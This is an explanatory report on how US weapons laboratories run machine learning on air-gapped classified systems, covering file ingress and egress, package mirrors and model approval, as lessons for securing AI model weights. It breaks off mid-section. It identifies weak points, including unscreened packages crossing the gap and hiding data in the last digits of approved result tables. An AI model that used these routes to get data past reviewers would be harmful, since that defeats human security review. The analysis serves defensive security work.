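# Machine learning on air-gapped classified supercomputers and secret cloud regions, and what frontier AI labs can learn from it

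## What a classified computer system is and why AI labs study it

A classified computer system is one that the US government has approved to hold classified information, such as nuclear weapons designs or intelligence reports. Some of these systems are among the largest computers in the world. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, three US national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, run classified supercomputers with no connection to the internet. Their scientists use them for machine learning as well as for simulating weapons. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft run secret regions, which are complete, disconnected copies of their commercial clouds for government customers.

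AI labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, have started to study these systems because they face a similar problem. They need to keep a very valuable file away from foreign intelligence services while many of their own staff work with it every day. The national laboratories have done research under that kind of constraint for decades. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo directs national security agencies to protect the most advanced AI models, and the facilities they run in, against foreign adversaries.

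### Why model weights are hard to lock away

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The research organization RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of all the computing, training data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains why theft is appealing. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

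Stealing weights means copying a file, so the owner still has the original. SecurityWeek's coverage of RAND's work noted that an advanced intruder can enter, copy the file and leave without altering it, so the owner may never find out. The owner also can't take the copy back. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

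The weights of a frontier model are somewhat easier to protect because they take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte through a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about three months. Research ideas are far smaller. RAND observed in a later study of how to protect them that algorithmic insights are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so securing the weights does little to protect them.

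According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require the ability to read its full weights. A customer or employee can send questions through an interface that returns only answers. Some research does require it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to protect AI labs against the most capable states. It lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as work that needs direct access. It would confine that work to "weight enclaves", isolated systems where every piece of code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. This would be a heavy burden for interpretability researchers, who may write many small programs a day to look inside a model.

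The draft's sponsors know this, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets the goal of reaching the highest level of security "while also maintaining productivity". Whether researchers can get much done under such rules is partly an empirical question, and the classified laboratories are the obvious place to look for an answer.

### Levels, categories and clearances

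The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the harm an official expects from unauthorized disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if in significant doubt. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, and this rule could plausibly apply to a training set.

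Nuclear weapons information is classified under its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Energy Department's contracting rules, in *904.401 Definitions*, define Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. Restricted Data is one of four categories listed in the Department of Energy's *Introduction to DOE Classification* (2017), a training course. A document's category is separate from its classification level, so a weapons document might be labeled Secret/Restricted Data, or S/RD.

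An AI lab's weights normally fall under neither regime. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't require government ownership, but it covers only nuclear matters. So an AI lab can copy the methods of classified work but doesn't get the legal system that supports them. The most important part it lacks is probably the security clearance.

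A clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information or special nuclear material. The Energy Department calls it an access authorization (*904.401 Definitions*). The government investigates people before granting one, and those who hold one are called cleared staff. The department's Q clearance is the most important one at the weapons laboratories. The department's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010) tells new holders that they are likely to receive access to nuclear information. AI labs cannot grant clearances, so Thiergart and colleagues substitute five private "sensitivity levels" with increasingly deep vetting. They leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help.

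Clearances control who can use a classified system, and a derivative classifier must approve any material before it leaves. This is a trained person who uses existing decisions and written guides to decide whether new material contains classified information. A scientist who wants to show a chart from a classified machine at a conference, for example, needs this approval. Under the executive order, people who apply derivative classification markings must train at least once every two years or lose the authority to apply them, unless they obtain a waiver. Only a specially appointed classifier may review documents that might contain Restricted Data.

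Systems and buildings need approval as well. Even a finished machine cannot handle classified information until a responsible official formally decides that it may, a decision called an authorization to operate. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, announced a cloud environment built with AWS. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud to receive an "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data, which, judging by the name, covers use across the weapons complex.

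Intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, a room or building that an official has accredited against detailed construction rules. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the rules cover walls and perimeter, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing, and protection against the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. They want AI labs to build to an applicable subset of these rules, with the company's own security chief as the accrediting official. The weapons laboratories also restrict what people can bring into their machine rooms. Staff and visitors normally leave all electronics outside the room that houses El Capitan, Livermore's largest machine. A visitor from the technology site ServeTheHome, who wrote *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025), took a phone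 inside only because it was the day of the dedication ceremony.

### What "air-gapped" means in practice

People who work with classified systems speak of a low side and a high side. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes the high side as the systems that require a highly secured environment and the low side as those that can stay connected to a network. Moving files to the high side is called ingress, and moving them back out is called egress. An air gap means that the high side has no network connection to the internet.

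Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message in an industry debate over security rules, quotes the standard technical definition of an air gap, in which two systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only manually, under human control. Software still has to reach the classified side and results have to leave it, so every working air-gapped system has at least one controlled route across the gap. The gap makes an attacker's work slower and riskier, and it forces the defender to decide, file by file or category by category, what may pass.

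Some operators replace the person carrying a disk with a one-way link, also called a data diode, which is built so that data can flow only from the low side to the high side. A common design puts a transmitter at one end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the other. A malicious file can still travel up the link, but it cannot use the link to send anything back, which a thief would need to do to steal weights. A one-way link that moves files automatically does not meet the strict definition of an air gap, though people often call the system behind it air-gapped. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes one-way links in its design for data centers that run protected AI models.

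An air-gapped system can span several sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026) describes an Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment for the nuclear weapons complex, with Livermore as the primary data center. The NNSA's new cloud will likewise connect laboratories, production plants and other sites. These networks can be large, with users in several states, but they have no path to the public internet. Thiergart and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI labs, with an air-gapped network that may span several data centers and a San Francisco office, and two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a capable state. If not, AI labs might have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which would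 make training across several sites very difficult.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its computing into three zones with increasingly restricted access. Users can reach most of the Collaboration Zone from the public internet. The Restricted Zone is also unclassified, but users must connect through the laboratory's private network or an equivalent at Los Alamos or Sandia. The Secure Computing Facility is the classified zone. It has a separate network, which Los Alamos and Sandia staff can also use if they have accounts and a connection. Livermore keeps shared offices with workstations on both the classified and unclassified networks for cleared users who have no classified connection in their office. The laboratory replicates many of its services in each zone so that work feels much the same in all of them, and it runs a service for moving files between zones.

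### Who runs these systems

The three weapons laboratories are the oldest operators, and Livermore is the best documented. They share machines, so a Sandia engineer may run jobs at Livermore, and all three use Venado, an AI-oriented supercomputer at Los Alamos. AWS and Microsoft, by contrast, sell computing to many agencies and try to keep their secret regions similar to the commercial product.

The two groups increasingly overlap, since the NNSA now puts weapons work into an AWS-built cloud. New companies are also entering the field. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, will run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers with the defense contractor Leidos.

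### From open machine to classified machine

A classified supercomputer does not usually start out classified. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how one machine, El Capitan, became classified. Its compute hardware arrived at Livermore between March and May 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed, on the Collaboration Zone network. Livermore formally accepted the machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025, so people had about nine months to work on it before it became classified.

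Much of that time went into testing. The vendor, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), ran many benchmarks, including one for neural networks. Livermore's milestone also required at least three unclassified scientific programs to run on the machine. One of them, a fluid-mixing simulation with 97.5 billion zones, had four times the throughput it had on Sierra, the previous flagship, while using half as many nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer).

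Engineers also fixed problems that appear only at full scale. When thousands of nodes start a Python program at once, they all search the shared file system for the same libraries and slow it down for everyone. Livermore addressed this with Spindle, a tool that copies the libraries to storage near each node, and the team tuned it for AI workloads during this period. Such work is presumably much easier while engineers can still look things up and exchange files freely with the vendor.

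In the open months before El Capitan began classified operations, researchers also used it for public science. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they demonstrated a tsunami early-warning system on it, and that work won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

After the move, a smaller relative stayed behind. Tuolumne is one-tenth the size of El Capitan and sits in the Collaboration Zone. In the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025), a set of training slides, Tuolumne is the "unclassified sibling system" for open science. That makes it a research machine in its own right, and it would be wrong to call it simply a development copy. Still, Livermore writes a single guide for users of the whole family, so a program that works on Tuolumne ought to need little change for El Capitan. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's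 *Using El Capitan Systems* lists a full production machine and a one-rack early-access machine for each zone:

| Zone | Production machine | Early-access machine |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration Zone (unclassified) | Tuolumne | Tioga |
| Restricted Zone (unclassified) | RZAdams | RZVernal |
| Secure Computing Facility (classified) | El Capitan | Tenaya |

A seventh machine, Hetchy, was used for early testing and development. Even the one-rack machines would each rank among the 250 most powerful systems in the world. The open machines also come with some restrictions. Livermore asks users of the main systems in all three zones to submit papers and presentations for review before publication, and says this is because some of the vendor's software is still in pre-release form.

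The same pattern holds for retirements and for ordinary clusters. By October 2025, Livermore had retired Sierra and its smaller unclassified relatives, Lassen and RZAnsel (Gonsiorowski, 2025, *LC User Meeting*). The *LC User Meeting* slides (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026) announce a classified cluster called Lynx and describe it as similar to Dane, an existing unclassified cluster.

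Los Alamos, by contrast, first ran Venado outside its classified network and then moved the whole machine onto that network in 2025. Venado opened in April 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips and supported research on materials, DNA and the energy grid before the move. Mark Chadwick, an associate director of the laboratory, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that Los Alamos had intended the move from the start and that the pace of AI innovation had made it quick. By August, an OpenAI reasoning model was running on Venado for staff of all three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

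None of Los Alamos's announcements mentions a smaller version of Venado kept for unclassified work. The planned successors look more like Livermore's arrangement. In October 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two machines from HPE and NVIDIA. Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current weapons-simulation machine. Vision will handle unclassified work and have AI capabilities similar to Mission's. NVIDIA, which has an interest in selling both, describes Vision as a place to test methods and train models "before moving into higher-consequence work". No other laboratory or supplier has said as clearly that the unclassified sister machine is for trying out work before it moves to the classified one.

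NNSA (2026) expects full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reports that a first test server was due in the summer of 2026, and that a system called Starlight, the first part of Mission, would follow later in the year. A third machine, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's internal research program. Until Mission and Vision are fully deployed, Los Alamos's open researchers seem to be without the AI machine they had in 2024, which is a disadvantage of moving a whole computer across the air gap instead of buying two.

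### How much outsiders can know

Most details of how these systems operate are secret or otherwise not public. Livermore publishes a good deal, including user manuals, meeting slides and technical summaries. But it restricts some of El Capitan's documentation to account holders, and it tells users that most information about computing at Los Alamos and Sandia requires a login at those laboratories. Any account of daily practice will therefore rely heavily on Livermore's documents, and Los Alamos and Sandia may do things differently.

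Each kind of public document has different weaknesses. Manuals give the rules staff are supposed to follow, but they are a poor guide to how long a step takes or how often people work around it. Press releases from laboratories and cloud companies are reliable on dates and hardware but usually give little detail about delays. Government investigations include much more unflattering detail, but most begin after something has gone wrong. Usage data are the scarcest. LeGendre and Bertsch include a chart of user jobs on El Capitan by size, but it ends on March 16, 2025, just before the machine moved to the classified side.

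## How Livermore's manuals say software gets in and results get out

Livermore Computing, the supercomputing center at Lawrence Livermore, describes file transfer to its classified networks as "a crucial capability" in its overview of AI services. It also publishes its user instructions, which are detailed enough to trace a piece of work from the first download to the last chart.

A researcher who wants to fine-tune an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone may download) on classified simulation results must do it inside the Secure Computing Facility, Livermore's classified zone. The model, the Python packages and her own code all start outside the facility, and anything she wants to show at a conference has to leave it.

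### What each zone may hold

Where users can work depends on their data. According to Livermore Computing, the Collaboration Zone may hold export-controlled information and most other unclassified information that the government restricts. The Restricted Zone may also hold two kinds of sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, one of them about naval propulsion. The Secure Computing Facility may hold material up to Secret/Restricted Data, including two of the "Sigma" categories, which the Energy Department uses for particularly sensitive weapons data.

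When Livermore Computing opened its other unclassified machines to foreign nationals from countries that the government considers sensitive, it also announced that work on restricted files would move to the Restricted Zone, a separate set of machines with more controls. Under the rules in Livermore Computing's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones, a.k.a. "The Enclave"*, users cannot connect from a Collaboration Zone machine to a Restricted Zone machine.

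The two unclassified zones share storage and some other equipment, but the classified facility is physically isolated and shares nothing with them. Livermore also has a second classified network, iSNSI, apparently for Secret material outside the nuclear weapons category.

### Sending a file in

Files cross the gap through the File Interchange Service (FIS). One version uses a one-way link and only carries files in. In the other, operators carry magnetic tape by hand in both directions.

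Before her first transfer, the researcher needs accounts on at least one unclassified and one classified machine, so she will normally already have her clearance. She then fills in an access form, Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025). For inbound transfers, she needs a relevant approved plan in a laboratory system called CAAS and the signature of her "computer coordinator". After that, nobody has to approve the individual files she sends in. According to Livermore Computing's FIS manual, inbound permission does not expire.

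To transfer a file, she opens a file-transfer session with the FIS server on the unclassified side, logs in with a PIN and a one-time code, and puts the file in a folder named TO. The server refuses connections from off site, even over the laboratory's private network, but she can log in remotely to an on-site computer and connect from there. The service queues the file within five minutes. It sends waiting files over the link in batches, and hers typically reaches a folder named FROM on the classified side within 10 to 15 minutes. She isn't notified when it arrives. Tape users do get an email, perhaps because an operator can confirm delivery, which a one-way link doesn't allow.

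Tape transfers generally take up to four hours. Operators watch the collection area, write a tape when enough files have built up or the oldest has waited long enough, and carry it to the classified server. Livermore recommends tape for inbound files only for very large one-time loads.

Twenty years ago tape was the only route, and it was much more restrictive. The August 2006 edition of Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* gives a limit of just under 2 GB per file and a total disk capacity of 36 GB on each side. Security rules required two people to perform and witness every inbound transfer. Usually only one operator worked on weekends, so there were no routine transfers then. A user in a hurry could phone the operations office and walk over to be the second person.

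Livermore Computing made the one-way link the default on February 11, apparently in 2014. It initially capped files at 10 GB and asked users to send no more than 20 GB at a time. The current manual lists no per-file limit and gives the capacity as 1 TB for the link and 3 TB for tape. It no longer mentions a second person for inbound transfers.

FIS can cause a lot of trouble for machine learning because it replaces hyphens, spaces and most other punctuation in file names with underscores, and it does not accept folders. A ready-built Python package has hyphens between the parts of its file name, and Python's installer rejects the file if they are missing. Large models usually come as many numbered files with hyphens in their names, plus an index that lists those names. Livermore's remedy is to pack everything into a single TAR archive before sending it and unpack it on the other side. Someone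 who doesn't know about the renaming could easily spend an afternoon on what would otherwise take a few minutes.

### The Python package mirror

The researcher shouldn't need FIS for ordinary Python packages. Livermore Computing runs a mirror on Nexus, a program that stores copies of software from public repositories, and has set pip, Python's standard installer, to use the mirror by default. When she installs a package on an unclassified machine, Nexus returns its stored copy or, if it has none, fetches the package from PyPI, the public index of Python software, and keeps a copy. Roughly every weekday morning, Livermore copies the whole mirror to the classified network, where users can install the same packages.

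The mirror replaced an older collection, the Python Wheelhouse, which had a slower turnaround. The mirror also serves JavaScript and Java software, as well as containers, which are programs bundled with everything they need to run. Sandia has its own container mirror.

Suppose the researcher starts a job on El Capitan at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday and it stops because a package is missing. She installs the package on an unclassified machine, which puts it in the cache within minutes. Livermore doesn't publish the time of the morning copy, but if it finishes by 8 a.m., she can resume 22 hours after the failure, having lost most of one working day. If the job stops at 10 a.m. on a Friday, the package arrives on Monday, 70 hours later. She still loses only one working day, plus the weekend's computing if she had planned to leave a long job running.

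If she discovers five missing packages one at a time, each only after the previous one arrives, getting them all would take a working week. This should be uncommon, because pip also fetches the other packages that each package lists as requirements. A mismatch between machines is more likely. Pip chooses the build that suits the Python version and processor of the computer it runs on, so a request from the wrong machine can put a file in the cache that won't install on El Capitan. It is safest to do a complete installation on Tuolumne, El Capitan's smaller unclassified sibling, before moving any work across.

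She can also avoid the overnight wait by downloading the package herself, packing it into an archive and sending it through the one-way link, which would take about 15 minutes. Livermore's public instructions don't forbid this. The mirror saves effort for hundreds of people who need the same common packages, and the link is there for emergencies. A full day is therefore closer to the usual delay after forgetting something than to a hard limit.

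Livermore Computing has also announced that the laboratory is phasing out support for Anaconda, another popular source of Python packages. As a result, users will probably depend more on the mirror.

The weak point is that any user's request on the unclassified side can add a package from PyPI to the cache, all of which then crosses the gap. Livermore describes no human approval of new packages and no malware scan, though it may well run scans that it doesn't advertise. If it doesn't, a user who mistypes a package name could fetch a malicious lookalike, a common trick on public indexes, and the package would reach the classified network by the next working morning. It would do nothing there until someone installed it, but that person would have little reason to suspect it.

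### How large a model can cross

A language model is far bigger than a Python package. The size of its weights is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the size of each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, the entire stated capacity of the one-way link.

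| Model | Size | Share of link capacity (1 TB) | Share of tape capacity (3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits | 70 GB | 7% | 2% |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 14% | 5% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 100% | 33% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 200% | 67% |

The capacity probably depends on disk space on the transfer servers, because Livermore Computing names available disk and the time to compute checksums (short codes used to check that a copy is exact) as the practical limits. All users share that space. A terabyte model would fit only when nobody else had files waiting, so the researcher would do better to send it in pieces and delete each one after collecting it. Tape would also work. Under the 2014 limits, the 140 GB model would have needed at least 14 files in seven loads. It would have been nearly four times the size of the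 server's disks in 2006.

Livermore doesn't publish the speed of the link. The link would have to sustain about 1.2 gigabits per second to deliver 140 GB in 15 minutes, and almost 9 to deliver 1 TB, so the usual figure of 10 to 15 minutes probably describes smaller files. At one gigabit per second, the 140 GB model would take 19 minutes and the terabyte model a little over two hours. At a tenth of that speed, the smaller model would take about three hours. Moving a model across the gap is unlikely to take more than a day or so, but getting permission to use it could take much longer.

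### Deciding whether a model may come in

Livermore prefers that most users not bring in their own models. It hosts open-weight models in all three zones, as Westlund (2026) told an outside review committee in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, and the center itself tracks which ones comply with policy. Livermore Computing describes running one's own model as a fallback for needs that the hosted models can't meet, such as custom builds or unusual sizes. Users who do this must make sure that the model is approved and notice if the approval is later withdrawn.

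The center has a decision guide for these users, apparently published around March 2026. The researcher first writes down the model's purpose, where it will run, who will use it, what data she will give it and what other systems it will connect to. She then records the model's name, version or commit hash (a code that identifies one particular state of a repository), download source, license and weight files, with checksums if they exist. This is sensible because two files with the same model name can differ in important ways, and an approval is of little use if nobody knows which file it covers.

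Next she has to find out where the model was developed, maintained and distributed. The guide's one example of a "hard stop" here is DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of AI models. The Energy Department does not authorize DeepSeek on any of its equipment or on any device that can reach its networks, and the ban includes the downloadable weights.

The DeepSeek ban dates from a Department of Energy memorandum of March 28, 2025. Wilcox (2025), in *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements*, extended it to all subcontractors of the company that runs Idaho National Laboratory and required them to report any DeepSeek product already installed on department equipment. Ewart and Nomura (2025), in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, told University of Idaho employees that the ban also covered equipment bought with the department's money. They blocked DeepSeek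 on the university's networks and ordered staff to delete any copies, but allowed limited exceptions with explicit authorization.

The reason for extending the ban to open weights on an isolated machine is less obvious. A common worry about DeepSeek is that its online service sends users' data to China, but a model inside the Secure Computing Facility cannot do that. Other possible reasons include hidden behavior trained into the weights and malicious code packaged with them. The department may not have made a final decision. According to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*, two national laboratories have studied the model, and a department official said some elements might be approved.

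After the country of origin comes the file format, because opening some kinds of model file can run code. The guide rates three formats:

- Safetensors files are low risk. They hold the numbers and a plain description of how to arrange them.
- GGUF files, which people often use to run models on ordinary computers, also contain text that the loading software interprets. An attacker could exploit this, so users should examine the extra content with suitable tools.
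- PyTorch .pt files are high risk. They rely on pickle, Python's method of storing objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out on loading.

The guide also warns against model packages that come with installers, opaque loading programs or complicated startup scripts. Users should treat a model download like a software installation and get a basic security review before running it.

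The last general checks concern provenance (where the training data came from) and the license. Provenance matters partly because developers often train one model on the output of another. An otherwise acceptable model may have learned from a banned one, and the guide treats that as a reason to stop. This is probably the hardest check for a user, because many developers say little about their training data. The researcher also confirms that the license allows her use, including further training, and stores a copy of it with the exact version of the model. Sharing a running model with colleagues or connecting it to tools and document collections requires additional steps.

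A user who is unsure at any point is supposed to stop and ask her information system security officer. The protection this gives depends on the officer and on whether she asks. The guide is a set of questions and relies on the user to be conscientious. The transfer service, FIS, treats a model like any other file, and Livermore describes nothing in it that would detect a forbidden model or a risky format.

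The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a security official to approve a rigorous assessment of an open-source model before staff use it. But the policy exempts basic and applied research, along with AI that forms part of a national security system, and it leaves contractors under existing rules. Much of the machine learning on classified supercomputers seems to fall under at least one of these exceptions, so the laboratory's own rules mainly govern it.

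### Taking results out

Livermore Computing prohibits most users from sending anything out of the Secure Computing Facility, so a researcher who has finished a training run may be unable to take a table of results back to the unclassified side. These users have a TO folder on the classified server, but files they put in it aren't transferred.

To get permission, she must list the kinds of file she wants to move and get approval from her division leader or department head, as well as the coordinator's signature. The form also names the pool of derivative classifiers who will review her files. Her permission lasts one year unless the form gives a different end date, and Livermore closes the account if she doesn't renew it promptly.

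Each transfer then goes through these steps:

1. She puts the file in her TO folder on the classified tape server and contacts a reviewer from her pool.
2. The reviewer moves the file to an area that she can't reach, so she can't change it during the review.
3. The reviewer copies it to another classified machine, reads it there, and has another classifier confirm the decision.
4. If the file fails, the review software deletes it and overwrites the disk space. If it passes, it joins the queue for tape.
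5. Staff carry the tape across, and she collects the file on the unclassified side one to two hours after the review.

Livermore gives no typical time for the review itself, which is probably the slowest part. The time depends on the file's length and how busy the reviewers are.

Reviewers must hold a Q clearance and may not review their own files, according to Livermore Computing's appointment form, *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2012). The federal rule on Restricted Data, which CustomsMobile reproduces, limits them to subjects where they have expertise, so a researcher in an unusual field may have few people to ask. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* similarly requires any data leaving a classified system to go through an authorized transfer point.

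The ordinary process accepts only plain text, and reviewers should reject any other kind of file (a binary file). A person can usually read everything in a text file, while a spreadsheet or program can contain material that doesn't appear on the screen. Text can still hide material, because some characters make one line print on top of another. The 2006 manual describes a viewing tool called MOLE that Livermore wrote partly for this reason. It displayed the hidden lines, counted them and rang a bell at each. Under the current instructions, reviewers just open the file in a text editor.

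Having reviewers read everything limits how much data can leave. A sample file in the 2006 manual has 408 lines and 21,957 characters, and MOLE showed 40 lines at a time. At that density, one megabyte of text fills about 465 screens. At five seconds per screen, a reviewer would need 39 minutes, and the confirming classifier would need another 39. Few people could look closely at numbers for that long, so researchers have good reason to send short summaries instead of full logs.

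Under the text rule, the retrained weights stay inside, because they are a binary file and their numbers come partly from classified data. A reviewer may handle a non-text file only under an approved plan that ensures it contains no hidden information. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a plan for model weights, since nobody can tell from the weights what a model has memorized. Writing the weights out as text would satisfy the format rule, but a reviewer would still have no basis for approving them. Charts are easier to get out, because Livermore has a special process for images and movies, and the researcher can also send the underlying numbers as text and redraw the chart outside.

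After getting a file out, a user still needs at least one more approval to publish the results or present them at a conference. The access form says users' work must go through the laboratory's normal review before anyone distributes it outside Livermore.

All of this takes skilled people's time. Gelbard and Hamilton estimate in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* that manually classifying government documents takes millions of labor hours. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has tried to make the work more convenient by building virtual desktops on which classifiers can review documents off site. The system discards each desktop after use and securely deletes what the reviewer worked on.

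It is harder to know how closely staff follow these procedures. Livermore's instructions are not entirely consistent. A short guide for reviewers requires a confirming review by a second classifier, while a longer description on the same web page leaves dual review up to each department. The longer description closely matches the 2006 manual, so Livermore has probably tightened the rule and left the old text in place. Reviewers may also lack the required authority. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) examined a claim that someone had signed a document as a classifier without proper authority, and made four recommendations to the manager of the Department of Energy's Los Alamos office to help prevent this.

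### Why the approvals differ by direction

The contrast between the two directions is large:

| | Into the classified side | Out of the classified side |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Any user with a FIS account | Only users with special permission |
| Who approves the user | Computer coordinator | Computer coordinator, and a division leader or department head |
| How long permission lasts | No expiry | One year by default |
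| Who reviews each file | Nobody, as far as the instructions show | Two derivative classifiers |
| File types | Any | Text, with a special process for images and movies |
| Route | One-way link or tape | Tape only |
| Usual time | 10 to 15 minutes by link, up to 4 hours by tape | 1 to 2 hours after the review ends |

Livermore Computing attributes the asymmetry to the need to verify that only unclassified content moves to the open network. Copying an unclassified file onto a classified machine discloses nothing, but copying a classified file the other way may disclose a secret, which can't be undone. It therefore makes sense to use a limited number of reviewers on outgoing files.

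The inbound controls mostly check the sender. The server confirms that the sender has an account, knows a PIN, holds the right token and is connecting from an on-site computer. The user is responsible for the content, and the manual instructs them to "safeguard against viruses, worms, trojan horses, and other hazards". The 2006 edition has almost the same sentence. Few scientists can reliably check a Python package with dozens of dependencies for such hazards, let alone a model with billions of parameters.

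A malicious file that gets in could still delete data, or alter a simulation slightly so that the results are wrong but nobody notices. Stealing information is much harder, because the program has no connection to the outside. It would have to hide the information in text that an authorized user chooses to send and two reviewers approve.

That is possible on a small scale. If a program controlled the last digit of each number in a table of 10,000 results, it could encode about four kilobytes, enough for a password or a few design parameters, and the table would look normal to a reviewer. Smuggling out the 140 GB model this way would take about 34 million such tables. Livermore's outbound rules therefore protect large files much better than they protect short secrets.

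### Moving files between the laboratories

A file that has reached Livermore's classified side can travel further without crossing the gap again. According to Livermore Computing, a user with a Los Alamos account can connect from a classified Livermore machine to Crossroads or Tycho, two classified machines at Los Alamos. She logs in with a valid Kerberos credential, a temporary digital ticket that proves her identity, instead of a password. The route to Los Alamos's open collaborative network is slower because she first has to pass through a gateway with a security token that Los Alamos issues.

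Copying files between the three weapons laboratories is similarly direct. According to Livermore Computing, each lab has a group of data-transfer computers on a shared classified network, with tools that send files to the other sites' storage systems or long-term archives. Livermore's instructions for these transfers mention no classification review, which is reasonable because the files never leave classified systems.

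This convenience means the laboratories share one another's inbound risks. If a harmful package gets through at one, a user can copy it to the other two in an ordinary transfer. Outsiders can't tell whether Los Alamos or Sandia inspects incoming files more thoroughly than Livermore appears to.

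## What Sandia's engineers measured when moving containers between networks

Grzybowski and Morse (2023), in *The Secure Container Image Mirror*, described a system their team at Sandia built to copy programs from one network to another over a one-way link. The system scans each program for known security flaws before sending it. Grzybowski and Morse also reported how long transfers took and what went wrong, which Livermore's manuals rarely do. They called the networks Network 1 and Network 2 and didn't give the classification of either.

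### Images and registries

The system moves container images. Each image holds a program with its libraries and settings, so the program should run the same way on any machine with compatible hardware. This suits AI software, which tends to have many dependencies that work together only in particular versions. Developers keep images on a server called a registry, which supplies them on request. In an image name such as "physics/solver:2.1", "physics" is the namespace (usually a team or project), "solver" is the repository and "2.1" is the version tag.

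A machine without internet access can't fetch container images from a public registry, so it needs a registry on its own network, which somebody has to keep up to date. Grzybowski and Morse's team hosts applications for customers on both networks and wanted the versions to match with little manual work.

Sandia National Laboratories already had a tool for copying source code between networks at different classification levels, which it described in a 2020 poster, *GitLab Autodiode Project*. When a developer saved a change on the lower network, the tool sent the project through a one-way link and replaced a read-only copy on the higher network. Developers there could add classified details in a separate project, so nobody had to write unclassified code on a classified machine. The tool didn't yet handle container registries.

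### How the image mirror works

Suppose a team publishes version 2.1 of its program to Quay, the Red Hat registry on Network 1. The sending half of the mirror regularly checks Quay for new images and compares their names with a list of rules. Each rule contains a name pattern and the highest severity of security flaw that an image can have and still be sent. The mirror also keeps a database of the images it has already processed, so it doesn't send them twice.

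Quay's built-in scanner, Clair, compares the contents of each image with published lists of vulnerabilities and rates any matches from Low to Critical. If the rule allows flaws up to Medium, an image with a High one stays where it is. Clair can only find flaws that have already been reported, so it would probably miss a new malicious package. This is still more screening than Livermore describes for its mirror of Python packages.

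An image that passes goes into a single archive, along with a small file that records its name, its destination and a digest (a code computed from its contents). The mirror then computes a keyed checksum for each of the two files, which protects against forged files as well as damaged ones. Anyone who replaces a file can compute a matching ordinary checksum, but a keyed checksum also requires a secret that only the two halves of the mirror should know. Grzybowski and Morse list unwanted uploads as a risk because the mirror sends its files through a general transfer service.

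That service carries the archive over the one-way link. On Network 2, the receiving half of the mirror regularly checks for new files with the right label, recomputes the checksums and publishes the image at the same location in a second registry. Users there can then run version 2.1 without anyone having to carry or approve anything by hand.

### Why the sender can't tell whether a file arrived

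On an ordinary network connection, the receiving computer confirms what it has received, and the sending computer resends anything that went missing. A one-way link has no return path for the confirmation.

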